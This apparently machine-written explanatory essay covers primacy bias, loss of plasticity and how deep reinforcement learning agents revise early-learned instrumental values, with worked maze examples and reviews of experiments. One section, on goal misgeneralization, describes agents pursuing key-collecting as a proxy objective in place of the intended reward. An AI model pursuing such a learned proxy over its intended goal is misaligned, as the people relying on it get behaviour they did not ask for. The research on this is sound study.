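# Loss of plasticity, primacy bias and the revision of early-learned instrumental values

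## How an instrumental value is stored, and what it takes to revise it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to do this, and researchers have found two ways earlier training can make these networks worse at learning. In primacy bias, an agent overfits its early experience, which harms later learning. In loss of plasticity, a network becomes less able to change its predictions in response to new training signals.

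Loss of plasticity and primacy bias both concern how well a network learns, but they also raise a question about what the agent has already learned. Agents come to seek things that bring no reward in themselves but lead to it, such as a key to a door with a reward behind it. Such things have instrumental value. Suppose an agent learns early to fetch keys, and later the doors no longer lead to reward. How long does it keep fetching keys, and does it continue longer than a newly built agent would because its network has become slow to change? Experimenters have measured the slowing of networks directly. The claim that this slowing makes learned values hard to revise is an inference, and much of it is still conjecture.

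### Reward and value

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, distinguish reward from value. The reward is a single number that the environment sends to the agent at each step, and it defines the agent's task. A value estimate is a number the agent stores for the future reward it expects from a state or an action. A state that gives no reward can have a high value because rewarding states regularly follow it. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Sutton and Barto describe values as secondary, since without rewards there would be nothing to predict, but choices are guided mostly by values.

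Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of a state as the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) once for every step of delay after the first.

A learner can estimate that sum by waiting until the episode ends, adding up the discounted rewards that actually came, and moving its old estimate part of the way toward the total:

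V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

Here G is the observed return and α is the step size, the fraction of the error that each visit corrects. Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the end. It updates the estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Many deep agents have two networks, a critic that estimates values and an actor that chooses actions. The critic's errors are the actor's training signal. Many agents also keep training on past experience stored in a replay buffer. In an agent with all three, an outdated value may persist in the critic's predictions or the actor's choices, and the buffer may still hold the experience that produced it.

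### A key, a door and a reward of 1

An agent in a small maze picks up a key, walks down a corridor to a door and opens it. The room behind the door gives a reward of 1, and nothing else in the maze gives any reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, being at the door is worth 1, being in the corridor is worth 0.9, and holding the key is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because the reward is discounted over two steps.

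A temporal-difference learner learns these values backwards from the goal. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the step size is 0.1. On the first trip only the door's estimate changes, to 0.1. On the second trip some of that value passes back to the corridor, whose estimate becomes 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. The key's estimate first changes on the third trip, to 0.00081. After enough trips the estimates for the door, corridor and key settle at 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Sutton and Barto connect this process to the psychologist Clark Hull's 1943 proposal that reinforcement in animals passes backwards from the goal to the stimuli that regularly come before it.

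At the end of training, the learner's entry for the key is only the number 0.81. The entry does not record that there is a door or that the key is valuable because of it. A reward of 0.9 one step nearer would have produced the same number. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, call this kind of storage caching and describe cached values as "divorced from the outcomes themselves". A cached value is a value estimate that a learner stores and reuses without recomputing it from a model of consequences.

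If the room behind the door is now empty, every trip returns 0. The number of further trips needed to bring the key's value down from 0.81 to 0.081 or less depends on how the agent stores and updates values.

Suppose a table learns from whole observed returns with a fixed step size of 0.1. Each empty trip leaves nine tenths of the old estimate, so a value that starts at 0.81 is 0.81 × 0.9ⁿ after n trips. It takes 22 trips to fall below a tenth of its starting value, since 0.9²¹ is about 0.109 and 0.9²² is about 0.098. This number is the same whether the table was trained on fifty profitable trips or a million, because only the current estimate carries over from the past.

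By contrast, if a table averages all its experience, its estimate after N visits that led to reward and M visits that did not is 0.81 × N/(N + M), which falls to a tenth of the old value when M = 9N. An agent that made 1,000 early visits has to make 9,000 later ones to reduce its estimate that far.

Averaging does have an advantage when the world stays the same. Sutton and Barto point out that a sample average is then certain to converge on the true value, whereas an estimate with a fixed step size never fully settles and keeps moving with the latest rewards. They consider this continued movement an advantage when the world changes, and they add that effectively changing problems are the most common kind in reinforcement learning. The averaging table becomes accurate by shrinking its step size (the nth visit corrects only 1/n of the error), so its steps are very small after a long history.

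Temporal-difference learning adds a further delay, because the fall in value has to pass back from the door just as the original rise did. With a step size of 0.1 and settled estimates, the key's value does not change on the first two empty trips, because the fall has not yet passed through the entries between the key and the room. After n empty trips, the key's value is 0.9ⁿ × (0.81 + 0.085n + 0.005n²), which first drops below a tenth of its initial 0.81 at n = 52.

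| How the learner values the key | Empty trips needed after 1,000 paying trips | Empty trips needed after 10,000 paying trips |
|---|---|---|
| Whole returns, fixed step size 0.1 | 22 | 22 |
| Temporal-difference learning, fixed step size 0.1 | 52 | 52 |
| Average of all returns | 9,000 | 90,000 |

The one-tenth threshold is arbitrary, and an agent's behaviour may change well before its estimate falls that far. If another errand in the maze were worth 0.5, an agent that always picks the higher estimate would stop fetching the key after 5 unrewarded trips with the fixed step size. With the average, it would take a little over 620, again assuming 1,000 rewarded trips beforehand, so the gap between the two learners is large at either threshold.

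So slow revision can arise without a neural network, and slowness alone is a poor sign that something has gone wrong inside a learner. An entrenched value is a learned value that later evidence changes much more slowly than it would change a fresh learner's. By this definition the temporal-difference table holds no entrenched values, because a table with a short history needs the same 52 trips. The averaging table does entrench its values. It needs 90 unrewarded trips to revise a value learned from ten rewarded trips, and 9,000 to revise one learned from 1,000. Any claim that a deep network entrenches its early values needs the same comparison, between an old network and a fresh one that face the same new evidence.

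### Recomputing the value instead

Instead of caching the key's value, an agent can store a model of the maze and compute the value whenever it has to choose. The model records what follows each action and the reward in each place. To value the key, the agent runs the model forward through the corridor and the door to the room, then discounts the reward listed there. Updating an instrumental value after the end it serves has changed is called revaluation, and an agent that plans this way can do it with almost no extra work. If it sees the empty room once and sets that reward to 0, the key is worth 0 at the next decision.

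Sutton and Barto make the same point with an imaginary rat in a maze with four goal boxes. The rat has learned that the best box holds a reward of 4. An experimenter then places it directly in that box, where it now finds a reward of only 1. A rat that plans will take a different route on its next run and collect 3 from another box, but a rat that relies on cached values has to walk the old route, perhaps many times, before the values along it change.

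The agent learned the planner's entry for the room from experience. If it computed that entry as an average over 1,000 full rooms and one empty one, it would still expect nearly the whole reward, and the key would keep nearly its whole value. Planning lets a change in the estimated value of the end reach the means without delay, but it doesn't speed up learning about the end.

Planning also takes more computation than using cached values. Daw and colleagues note that searching a deep tree of possible futures takes memory and time and is prone to error, while reading a stored number takes little computation. Carvalho and colleagues add that good models are hard to learn in complex settings such as video games, which is why much modern work uses methods without a model. The deep agents used to study primacy bias and loss of plasticity mostly cache their values.

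Psychologists use outcome devaluation to tell the two arrangements apart. An experimenter trains an animal to act for a reward, separately makes the reward unappealing, and then watches whether the animal still acts when no reward is on offer. Sutton and Barto describe the classic version, which Adams and Dickinson ran in 1981. Rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then withdrew the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely and injected one group with lithium chloride, a poison that causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever came back, disconnected from the pellet dispenser, the injected rats pressed it significantly less than the others did from the start. They had never felt sick after pressing the lever, so a stored value for pressing could not have changed. The widely accepted explanation is that the rats combined the knowledge that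 pressing brings pellets with the knowledge that pellets are now bad.

A year later Adams varied the amount of training. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back sharply after devaluation, while rats that had made 500 hardly changed and, if anything, pressed harder. Daw and colleagues explain the shift by proposing that the brain runs a planner and a cache side by side and relies on whichever is less uncertain. The planner makes better use of scarce data, so it controls behavior early in training. The cache becomes less uncertain with practice, and it avoids the errors that build up in a long search.

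The evidence that long training fixes values is mixed. Daw and colleagues list animal studies in which actions stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training. This happened when rats had two different actions for two different rewards, and when the action was close to the reward, such as going to the food tray. In people the effect has been hard to produce. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five experiments between 2011 and 2016 that tried to induce habits through repetition, and all five failed. The way a person learns may matter more than the length of training. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, the people who showed signs of planning during training were the ones who later responded to devaluation. These findings don't settle anything about neural networks, but the design of the animal tests can be applied to them.

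A learner can pass a devaluation test without planning, as Carvalho and colleagues explain using a third kind of learner, which relies on the successor representation. This is a table of how often, with discounting, each later state follows from each earlier one. The learner stores rewards separately and multiplies the two together when it needs a value. In the maze, its entry linking the key to the room is 0.81. If the room's reward falls to 0, the key's value immediately becomes 0.81 × 0 = 0, so the learner passes the test. But if someone bricks up the door and leaves the reward where it is, the 0.81 is wrong, and only further experience in the maze will correct it.

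Momennejad and colleagues used this difference in a 2017 experiment, which Carvalho and colleagues review. Human participants learned that one starting state led through a second state to $10, and that another led to $1. They then relearned only the later part of each sequence, with the payoffs swapped for some participants and the routes to the payoffs swapped for others. Participants adapted in both conditions, as planners would, but they did significantly better when only the payoffs had changed. The team concluded that people combine planning with cached predictions.

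Artificial agents show a similar contrast. *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022) moved the reward after training. Agents that used successor representations changed their behaviour within a few episodes. Agents that relied only on cached values kept returning to the old location for many episodes, which made them much less likely to find the new reward. An agent may therefore keep an old value partly because its own behaviour prevents it from encountering evidence against that value.

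### An estimate or a goal

So far "value" has meant a stored number. In discussions of AI safety, the word often means a goal that the agent pursues, and the two can differ. An agent that stores a high estimate for keys may fetch them only because of what it expects them to lead to, or it may behave as though keys were worth having for their own sake.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only way to earn reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned nothing and collecting them delayed the reward. They conclude that the agent had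 learned an objective, collecting keys, that was only instrumentally useful for the intended one.

This result shows little about revision, because the agent never trained on the test mazes and so had no chance to learn that keys had become plentiful. It shows how a learned tendency carries over to new conditions. It does not show whether the agent has a goal in any rich sense, since inflated estimates for picking up keys could produce the same detours. Langosco and colleagues say that other objectives might explain the behaviour, and that a plausible proxy is enough for their purposes.

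An agent's behaviour often doesn't show whether it wants keys for themselves or only to open chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a later version of the game to compare the true goal, which rewards only chests, with a proxy goal that also rewards keys. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to roughly the same behaviour, because an agent that wants keys for themselves will still open chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent with the proxy goal usually takes long detours, while one with the true goal does not.

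In agents with both an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts reward, the two networks can learn different proxies. Langosco and colleagues found this in another of their games, where the agent had to reach a coin. The critic had learned to favour a particular location and the actor had not. The question of what such an agent values may therefore have two answers, one for each network.

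Most experiments on primacy bias and loss of plasticity measure predictions, scores or the speed of learning, so they are mostly evidence about value in the first sense, the stored estimate. Applying their results to goals requires the further assumption that whatever slows the revision of an estimate also slows the revision of what the agent pursues.

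## Overfitting to early experience

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) uses the term primacy bias for "a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages the rest of the learning process". A network overfits when it matches a small set of examples so closely that its predictions elsewhere get worse. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have found that people who hear a series of facts often generalise from the first few and pay less attention to later ones.

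Nikishin and colleagues describe their definition of the primacy bias as broad and allow that the bias has several causes. They consider it specific to agents that use function approximation, meaning a network or other formula with shared parameters instead of a table. Training on one table entry leaves the others unchanged, but every update to a network changes weights that many predictions share, so heavy training on a few early steps can alter estimates for situations the agent has not yet met.

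An agent that learned early to fetch keys could therefore keep overvaluing them because it fitted the early, rewarded trips too closely. Alternatively, its early training could leave it with a critic whose estimates are wrong in general, for reasons that have little to do with keys. The 2022 experiments showed that early training can do lasting damage, but they did not determine what kind.

### Old experience gets more replay

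A replay buffer holds transitions (single steps of experience, each with its state, action, reward and next state), and the agent trains on random draws from them. Suppose an agent makes U updates per step and draws B transitions for each update. At step t the buffer holds t transitions, so each one can expect UB/t draws during that step. Adding these up from step i, when a transition enters the buffer, to step T gives

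UB × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/T) ≈ UB × ln(T/i)

The table shows the result for batches of 256 and a run of 1,000,000 steps.

| Step at which the transition entered the buffer | Expected draws, 1 update per step | Expected draws, 32 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,770 | 56,600 |
| 10,000 | 1,180 | 37,700 |
| 100,000 | 590 | 18,900 |
| 500,000 | 177 | 5,680 |
| 900,000 | 27 | 863 |

Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this result in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control*. For every transition after the first, the expected number of draws divided by UB differs from the logarithm by less than 1. Summed over the whole run, the formula gives the first tenth of the agent's experience about a third of all draws, and the first half about 85%.

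At any one moment, though, uniform sampling is equally likely to draw any stored transition. The transition from step 1,000 is drawn more often in total only because it has been in the buffer longer, and it is drawn most often at the start. A third of its 1,770 draws come before step 10,000, when the buffer is still small and the agent trains repeatedly on the same few thousand steps.

Researchers disagree about how much the skew in total draws matters. Fan and Ramadge (2021), in *Explaining Off-Policy Actor-Critic From A Bias-Variance Perspective*, found that weighting each transition by one over its age makes total draws almost even. On five simulated robot tasks, agents that sampled this way did better than agents that sampled uniformly. They explain this by the source of the data rather than by damage to the network. Old transitions come from old policies, so an agent that trains mostly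 on them learns about behaviour it has since given up.

Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?*, varied the amount of replay on 13 simulated humanoid tasks, from 2 updates per step down to one every 16 steps, and from 256 transitions per batch down to 16. Favouring recent experience helped a lot when the agent replayed little, but performed about the same as uniform sampling when it replayed more. Primacy bias gets worse as the replay ratio rises, yet correcting uniform sampling's skew toward early experience helped least when the agent replayed more, which counts against the skew as the main cause of the bias. The evidence is limited, however, because their highest replay ratio was 2, while agents that suffer badly from primacy bias often make 9 or 32 updates per step. Their agent's networks also included normalisation,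 which may already have protected it.

DrQ, an agent that learns from camera images, provides a cleaner test because it keeps only its latest 100,000 transitions. By step 200,000, its buffer holds nothing from the first 100,000 steps. Yet Nikishin and colleagues raised its scores by resetting the weights in its last layers to new random values at that point and every 200,000 steps afterwards. The resets left the buffer unchanged, so whatever they removed must have been in the networks.

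### Priming and the swapped buffer

Nikishin and colleagues tested an extreme case to see how much harm early data could do. They trained Soft Actor-Critic, an actor-critic agent with a replay buffer and a bonus for keeping its actions varied, on quadruped-run, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot has to run. A normal agent made one update per step. The primed agent collected 100 samples, made 100,000 updates on those samples alone, and then resumed normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

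With batches of 256, priming on this scale draws each sample about 256,000 times. Nikishin and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system would train this way. They report similar, milder trouble at the replay ratios researchers use, and found that resetting the networks helped more as the ratio rose.

In their other main experiment, which used no artificial priming, they trained Soft Actor-Critic on the same task with 9 updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then trained a new agent with the same settings and fresh random weights, using the failing agent's data as its initial replay buffer. The new agent improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. Nikishin and colleagues conclude that the failing agent had collected adequate data but could not learn from it.

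This is close to the comparison needed to support a claim of entrenchment, in which an old network and a fresh one get the same evidence. It also shows that 9 updates per step are not harmful in themselves, because the new agent made just as many. But the two agents differed in more than their weights. The failing agent had trained on a small buffer that grew slowly, while the new one had a large and varied buffer from its first update. So the experiment shows that the order of the data mattered and that its effects stayed in the network, but it doesn't show what those effects were. The reward also never changed, so the failing agent's slowness to find a good way of running doesn't show that it would be slow to give up a behavior that was no longer rewarded.

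Nikishin and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that can make early damage worse. A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so a bad policy leads to bad data, whereas in ordinary supervised learning a model's mistakes don't change its training set. Suppose that in the maze the critic overrates a dead end near the start. The actor keeps walking into it, the buffer fills with steps from the dead end, and the agent rarely sees the door. The next round of training then has little data that could improve the policy.

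The swapped buffer shows that this loop was not the main problem in quadruped-run, since the failing agent's data was good enough for a fresh network to learn from. The team found the same thing in a pole swing-up task where the agent gets a reward only when it succeeds. DrQ's critic learned nothing useful, although about 2% of the trajectories in its buffer reached the goal and earned the reward.

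The 2022 paper also includes a different kind of failure. In walker-stand, where a simulated two-legged figure has to stand up, the critic's estimates grew far too large and had not returned to normal hundreds of thousands of steps later. Nikishin and colleagues said such patterns were frequent, but studying them was not their main aim.

### Value estimates that run away

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the priming experiment and examined the critic more closely. They used finger-spin, an easier task in which a simulated finger has to spin an object. They collected 1,000 random samples, trained Soft Actor-Critic on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates, and then resumed normal training, with five random seeds for each setting.

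The critic's estimates started at a reasonable level and then grew enormously during priming, even for the states and actions in the 1,000 samples. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so no true value can be above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The more updates the agents made during priming, the larger their estimates became and the longer they took to start learning afterwards. Many did eventually learn, and Hussing and colleagues conclude that learning after priming is possible but takes a long time and many samples.

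Hussing and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict the 2022 experiment, because they used a different task and ten times as many samples. In some of their runs, the critic's value estimates came down gradually. In others they fell suddenly, and the critic's features (the numbers its last hidden layer passes to the output) lost much of their variety. Some of these agents regained that variety when new data arrived and went on learning, but others stayed stuck. Hussing and colleagues suggest that this may be what happened in the 2022 experiment.

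They trace the growth to actions that the agent has never tried. The critic's target for a stored transition is the reward plus 0.99 times its estimate for the next state and the action the actor would now choose there. If the buffer contains no example of that action in that state, no data will correct errors in the estimate. Training the actor makes this worse because it favors the actions with the highest estimates, including overestimates.

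Training can amplify the critic's error about an untried action. Suppose the critic's estimate for that action is too high by 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The target for the stored transition is then too high by 0.99, and training raises the stored estimate to match. Because the two estimates share weights, the estimate for the untried action also rises. If it rises by 1.1 for each 1 that the stored estimate gains, the error is multiplied by 0.99 × 1.1 = 1.089 each round and reaches about 5,000 after 100 rounds. If it rises by only 0.9, the error is multiplied by 0.891 each round and soon becomes negligible. The error doesn't grow this way in a table, because training on the stored action does not change the entry for an untried one.

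Hussing and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a term to the actor's training that kept its actions close to those in the buffer. The estimates still grew, but much less. The added term is useful for diagnosing the problem but is a poor remedy, because an agent that always stays close to its old actions can't explore.

The optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes in the weights, also played a part. Most deep agents use Adam, which keeps running averages of recent gradients (the first moment, or momentum) and of their squares (the second moment). It divides each step by the square root of the second moment. To find out which average mattered, Hussing and colleagues primed agents with two other optimisers. With plain gradient descent plus momentum, which has no second moment, the runaway growth almost vanished. With RMSProp, which has a second moment but no momentum, it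 was even larger than with Adam. The growth therefore seems to come from Adam's second moment rather than from momentum. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and the result depended on the type of unit in the network. With the more common ReLU units, plain gradient descent made the actor diverge.

Recovery is also slow partly because of how the critic's targets are calculated. Suppose priming leaves every estimate 5,000 too high. The target includes the next state's estimate, so after discounting it is 4,950 too high, and fitting the critic to it removes only 1% of the excess. Soft Actor-Critic also takes its targets from a copy of the critic, which in these experiments moved 0.5% of the way toward the critic at each update. Together, these reduce the excess by about 0.005% per update. At that rate, an excess of 5,000 takes roughly 170,000 updates to fall below 1, even if the critic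 fits every target perfectly.

This estimate is idealised, but it is consistent with the hundreds of thousands of steps in walker-stand. It also means that revision can be this slow without any loss of plasticity, because a network that could learn anything as fast as a new one would still take this long if it started with the same inflated values. In the key maze, by contrast, each trip ends in the room, so the door's estimate is always compared with a real reward, and the correction passes back from there.

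The same growth appeared in ordinary training. On humanoid-run with 32 updates per step and no priming, the value estimates diverged at different times in different runs, and not only near the start. Hussing and colleagues suspect that divergence depends less on how much experience the agent has than on how much of the range of states and actions that experience covers. In several tasks, high replay ratios did almost no harm, while in others the estimates diverged even with one update per step. Divergence was most likely in tasks where early rewards were small and uninformative. A maze that gives a reward only behind one door has this feature, so an agent that depends on instrumental values may be most likely to have diverging estimates in this kind of task.

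They argue against overfitting as the explanation because the critics were badly wrong on their own training data. An overfitted critic would be accurate on that data and wrong elsewhere.

### Limiting the critic's scale

Hussing and colleagues first tried weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Both reduced the growth without stopping it, and both need tuning for each task. Soft Actor-Critic already takes the lower of two critics' estimates, a standard guard against overestimation, but this had not been enough either.

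They then changed how the critic produces its output. The critic turns a state and an action into a list of features x, and multiplies the features by a final set of weights w to get the estimate. In output feature normalisation, the critic first divides the features by their length:

Q(s, a) = w · x/‖x‖

The normalised features always have length 1, so the estimate can never exceed the length of the final weight vector w, whatever the earlier layers do. If w has length 50, the estimate can be at most 50, whereas unnormalised features of length 50 could produce an estimate of 2,500 with the same weights. The critic can still learn large values when the rewards justify them, but only through the final weights. The change takes one line of code.

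With the features rescaled, agents primed for 100,000 updates began to learn as soon as normal training resumed, and their estimates were about the right size for the rewards they were getting. The samples, the number of updates and the optimiser were the same as before. Rescaling the features probably would not have helped if the harm had come from fitting the 1,000 samples too closely.

The team also tested the normalised agent in ordinary training without resets, on 15 tasks with ten seeds each. It scored well above the same agent without normalisation at both 8 and 32 updates per step. With 8 updates per step, it did about as well on average as an agent that used resets and 32 updates per step. On a set of harder tasks with a simulated dog, Soft Actor-Critic with resets did no better than a random policy, while the normalised agent did very well with one update per step.

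Even with normalisation, scores fell slightly when Hussing and colleagues raised the replay ratio from 8 to 32. Resetting the actor alone recovered a meaningful part of the drop, and resetting the critic as well recovered more. In one hopping task, taking the lower of two value estimates seemed to make the agent too pessimistic, and a single normalised critic did better. They conclude that runaway values are a major cause of failure at high replay ratios but probably not the only one.

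This suggests that a lasting effect of early training in the maze may come from a diverged critic. If an agent had learned the key's value accurately and couldn't revise it, its critic would still estimate that value at about 0.81 after the room was empty. A diverged critic may hold estimates in the thousands for the key, the corridor and the wall beside it. Evidence would change these estimates slowly, so they might count as entrenched by the definition used here, although the agent never learned them from reward. Much of what persisted in the priming experiments was divergence of this kind.

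The results leave more room for an early lesson to persist in the actor than in the critic. Hussing and colleagues did not study why resetting the actor helped, and they knew of no work that had. An actor that kept an early habit after its critic recovered would be more like the agent that keeps fetching keys.

### Later evidence on both accounts

The same team (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) followed up the idea that untried actions cause the problem. In *MAD-TD*, they trained a model of the environment alongside the agent and added a small amount of model-generated data to the critic's training. This data can cover actions the actor now prefers but has not tried. Adding it stabilised training at high replay ratios and reduced overestimation.

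Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed independent support in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*. They did 612 training runs on five simulated robot tasks, using very wide critics without normalisation and 2 to 16 updates per step. They stopped any run whose critic error or value estimates exploded. On the HalfCheetah task at 16 updates per step, more than three quarters of the units in the critic's last hidden layer became almost inactive, a symptom researchers often associate with loss of plasticity. The agents' scores kept rising anyway, their value estimates stayed in the hundreds, and none of these runs had to be stopped. Periodically resetting the critic improved their scores further, so the inactive units may still have hurt performance.

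Early training affected which runs exploded, mainly through how fast the estimates grew. With 4 updates per step on Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, 31 of 64 runs exploded within 80,000 steps, although the runs differed only in their random seed. When Bu and colleagues compared pairs of runs, the run whose estimates grew faster between steps 5,000 and 15,000 exploded earlier about 78% of the time on Walker2d and 98% of the time on Ant, a four-legged task. The share of inactive units predicted which run would explode first no better than chance.

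The value estimates grew more slowly than the constant-ratio growth in the calculation above. In every exploding run that the team fitted, the logarithm of the estimates rose at a decreasing rate. The experiments also do not fully support the title's claim that growing values are not recoverable, because the team stopped each run when it exploded and so could not see whether it would have recovered, as some of Hussing and colleagues' agents did.

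The result also depends on the size of the networks. With standard networks and smaller batches, none of 24 Walker2d runs exploded in 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per step. Bu and colleagues also tested layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each hidden layer. None of the 32 runs with it exploded, while 17 of the 32 matching runs without it did. But in the 15 pairs where neither run exploded, the normalised agents scored lower, with a median of about 85 against about 252 for the others.

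Some recent papers still accept the original explanation. The introduction to *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting* (2025) attributes primacy bias to overfitting on early exploration, which the replay buffer then reinforces. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) repeats the 2022 explanation but adds that researchers do not yet understand exactly why resets work.

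Kang and colleagues make the strongest case that old data itself does lasting harm. They trained several versions of Soft Actor-Critic with 10 updates per step, all with layer normalisation, which should have limited runaway values. Every 100,000 steps they measured the critic's error across the whole buffer. Without resets, the error was high throughout. With seven resets over the run, it was much lower but still rose on the newest data as training went on. They interpret this as continued overfitting to old experience, because resets leave the old transitions in the buffer, where they are still replayed more often than newer ones.

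The error on new data may simply reflect that the agent has trained least on its newest transitions, which any learner might be expected to predict worst. Kang and colleagues also changed the sampling so that a transition's weight shrinks with age down to a fixed minimum, and they added new layers to the critic during training. The agent with both changes scored 53% higher than the agent with resets alone on a humanoid walking task and 27% higher on HalfCheetah. Because its network also grew, those gains can't be credited to the replay change alone.

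## How networks lose the ability to learn new targets

A critic whose estimates have diverged learns slowly because its predictions start far from the true values. A network can also learn slowly because earlier training has left its weights in a state where further training makes little progress, regardless of its current predictions. To detect this loss of plasticity, researchers need a test that separates the ability to learn from the accuracy of current estimates.

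### Measuring plasticity

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, give a network new learning problems and measure how well it does on them after a fixed amount of training:

P(θ) = b − E[ℓ(θ*)]

Here θ stands for the network's current weights and ℓ for the loss (the average error) on a randomly chosen problem. The optimiser trains the network on that problem for a fixed number of steps, starting from θ and ending with the weights θ*. E is the average over many such problems. The baseline b is the loss of a trivial predictor, such as one that always answers with the average target. Loss of plasticity after t steps is P(θₜ) − P(θ₀), so a negative number means the network has become worse at learning.

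Suppose the baseline is 0.5. A fresh network ends with an average loss of 0.05, so its plasticity is 0.45. After a million steps of reinforcement learning, the same network ends with a loss of 0.3 on problems of the same kind, so its plasticity has fallen by 0.25 to 0.2. The size of the drop doesn't depend on the baseline, which cancels in the subtraction.

The problems should not favour anything the network already knows, so Lyle and colleagues build this probe task from random functions. They take observations from the agent's replay buffer and give each observation x the target

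g(x) = a + sin(10⁵ × f(x))

where f is another network of the same design with random, untrained weights. Multiplying by 100,000 scrambles its output. Two observations whose f values differ by only 0.0001 end up 10 radians apart inside the sine, more than one and a half full cycles, so even similar observations get unrelated targets. The offset a equals the network's current average prediction. Without it, a network whose estimates had moved away from zero would have to correct that first, and a fresh network would have an unfair advantage.

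Every 5,000 steps, the team paused the agent and trained copies of its network on ten of these functions, for 2,000 steps each. They recorded the final losses, and the agent then continued from its saved weights. A fresh network can solve the task in 2,000 steps, but one that needed 20,000 would still have a high loss when training stopped.

The probe's targets are also much more irregular than most changes in value. When the room in the maze becomes empty, the values of the door, the corridor and the key all fall together. The probe does not measure how quickly a network can make a smooth change like that. Lyle and colleagues chose scrambled targets because they wanted a measure that covered any future task, but they acknowledge that other targets might give different numbers.

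Other definitions compare the trained network with a fresh one. In their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) take the network's final loss on the latest task, after all the earlier training, and subtract the final loss of a fresh network trained only on that task. A claim of entrenchment needs the same comparison, but for a single value instead of a whole task. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) also compare with a fresh network, and they point out that a loss of plasticity need not be permanent, because a network can enter a region of weights where learning is slow and later leave it.

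Temporal-difference learning requires a lot of plasticity because its targets change as it learns. In the maze, the target for the corridor is 0.9 times the current estimate for the door. That target is 0.09 after the first trip and rises to 0.9 as the door's estimate approaches 1, although nothing in the maze has changed. Deep agents usually compute their targets from an older copy of the network, and each time the agent refreshes the copy, all the targets change at once.

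To study this effect alone, Lyle and colleagues in 2023 built a task in which the agent sees an image and earns a reward of 1 for naming its class. The next image is chosen at random, so the agent's actions don't affect which images it sees. They trained deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of every action and mostly take the highest-valued one, on this task. The networks still lost plasticity, even when the images were simple handwritten digits.

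### Forgetting, poor generalisation and slow learning

A network that loses plasticity becomes worse at learning new targets. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task makes the network worse at an old one. *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026) gives two immediate causes of forgetting. Gradients for the new task can raise the loss on the old one, and updates to the output layer can shift the boundaries between old classes toward the new classes. The paper treats loss of plasticity as a slower change, in which the network's internal representations become increasingly constrained as tasks accumulate.

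A network can forget quickly and still learn slowly, because erasing an answer is easier than learning one. Lyle and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of digits, then reshuffled the labels and continued training. The network quickly lost confidence in its old answers, and many of its units became inactive. It began to fit the new labels only after that. A network with little plasticity might erase its old answers quickly but take a long time to learn new ones. In the maze, such a network could lose its estimate of 0.81 for the key within a few updates and still be slow to learn what anything else is worth.

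Early training can also leave a network able to learn but worse at generalising. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the warm-start problem. A network trained on part of a dataset and then on all of it fits the data sooner than a fresh network but does worse on new examples. Studies of plasticity usually measure performance on the training data instead. Juliani and Ash also distinguish loss of plasticity from overfitting, because a cure for loss of plasticity should improve performance on both training and new data.

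Both the warm-start problem and loss of plasticity appeared in a small grid world where an agent collects blue jewels and avoids red ones. In one condition, each round added 100 new mazes to the old ones. Agents that kept their weights benefited somewhat from earlier rounds when performing on the training mazes, but did worse on unseen mazes than agents that started each round with fresh weights. In another condition, 100 new mazes replaced the old ones each round. Agents that kept their weights then did worse on the training mazes too, although every round's mazes came from the same distribution.

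### Thousands of tasks in a row

The most extensive demonstration comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They made a long sequence of tasks from pairs of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each pair, they trained the network for 250 passes through 1,200 images and tested it on 200 others. The tasks do not get harder over time, so a lasting fall in accuracy means the network has become worse at learning.

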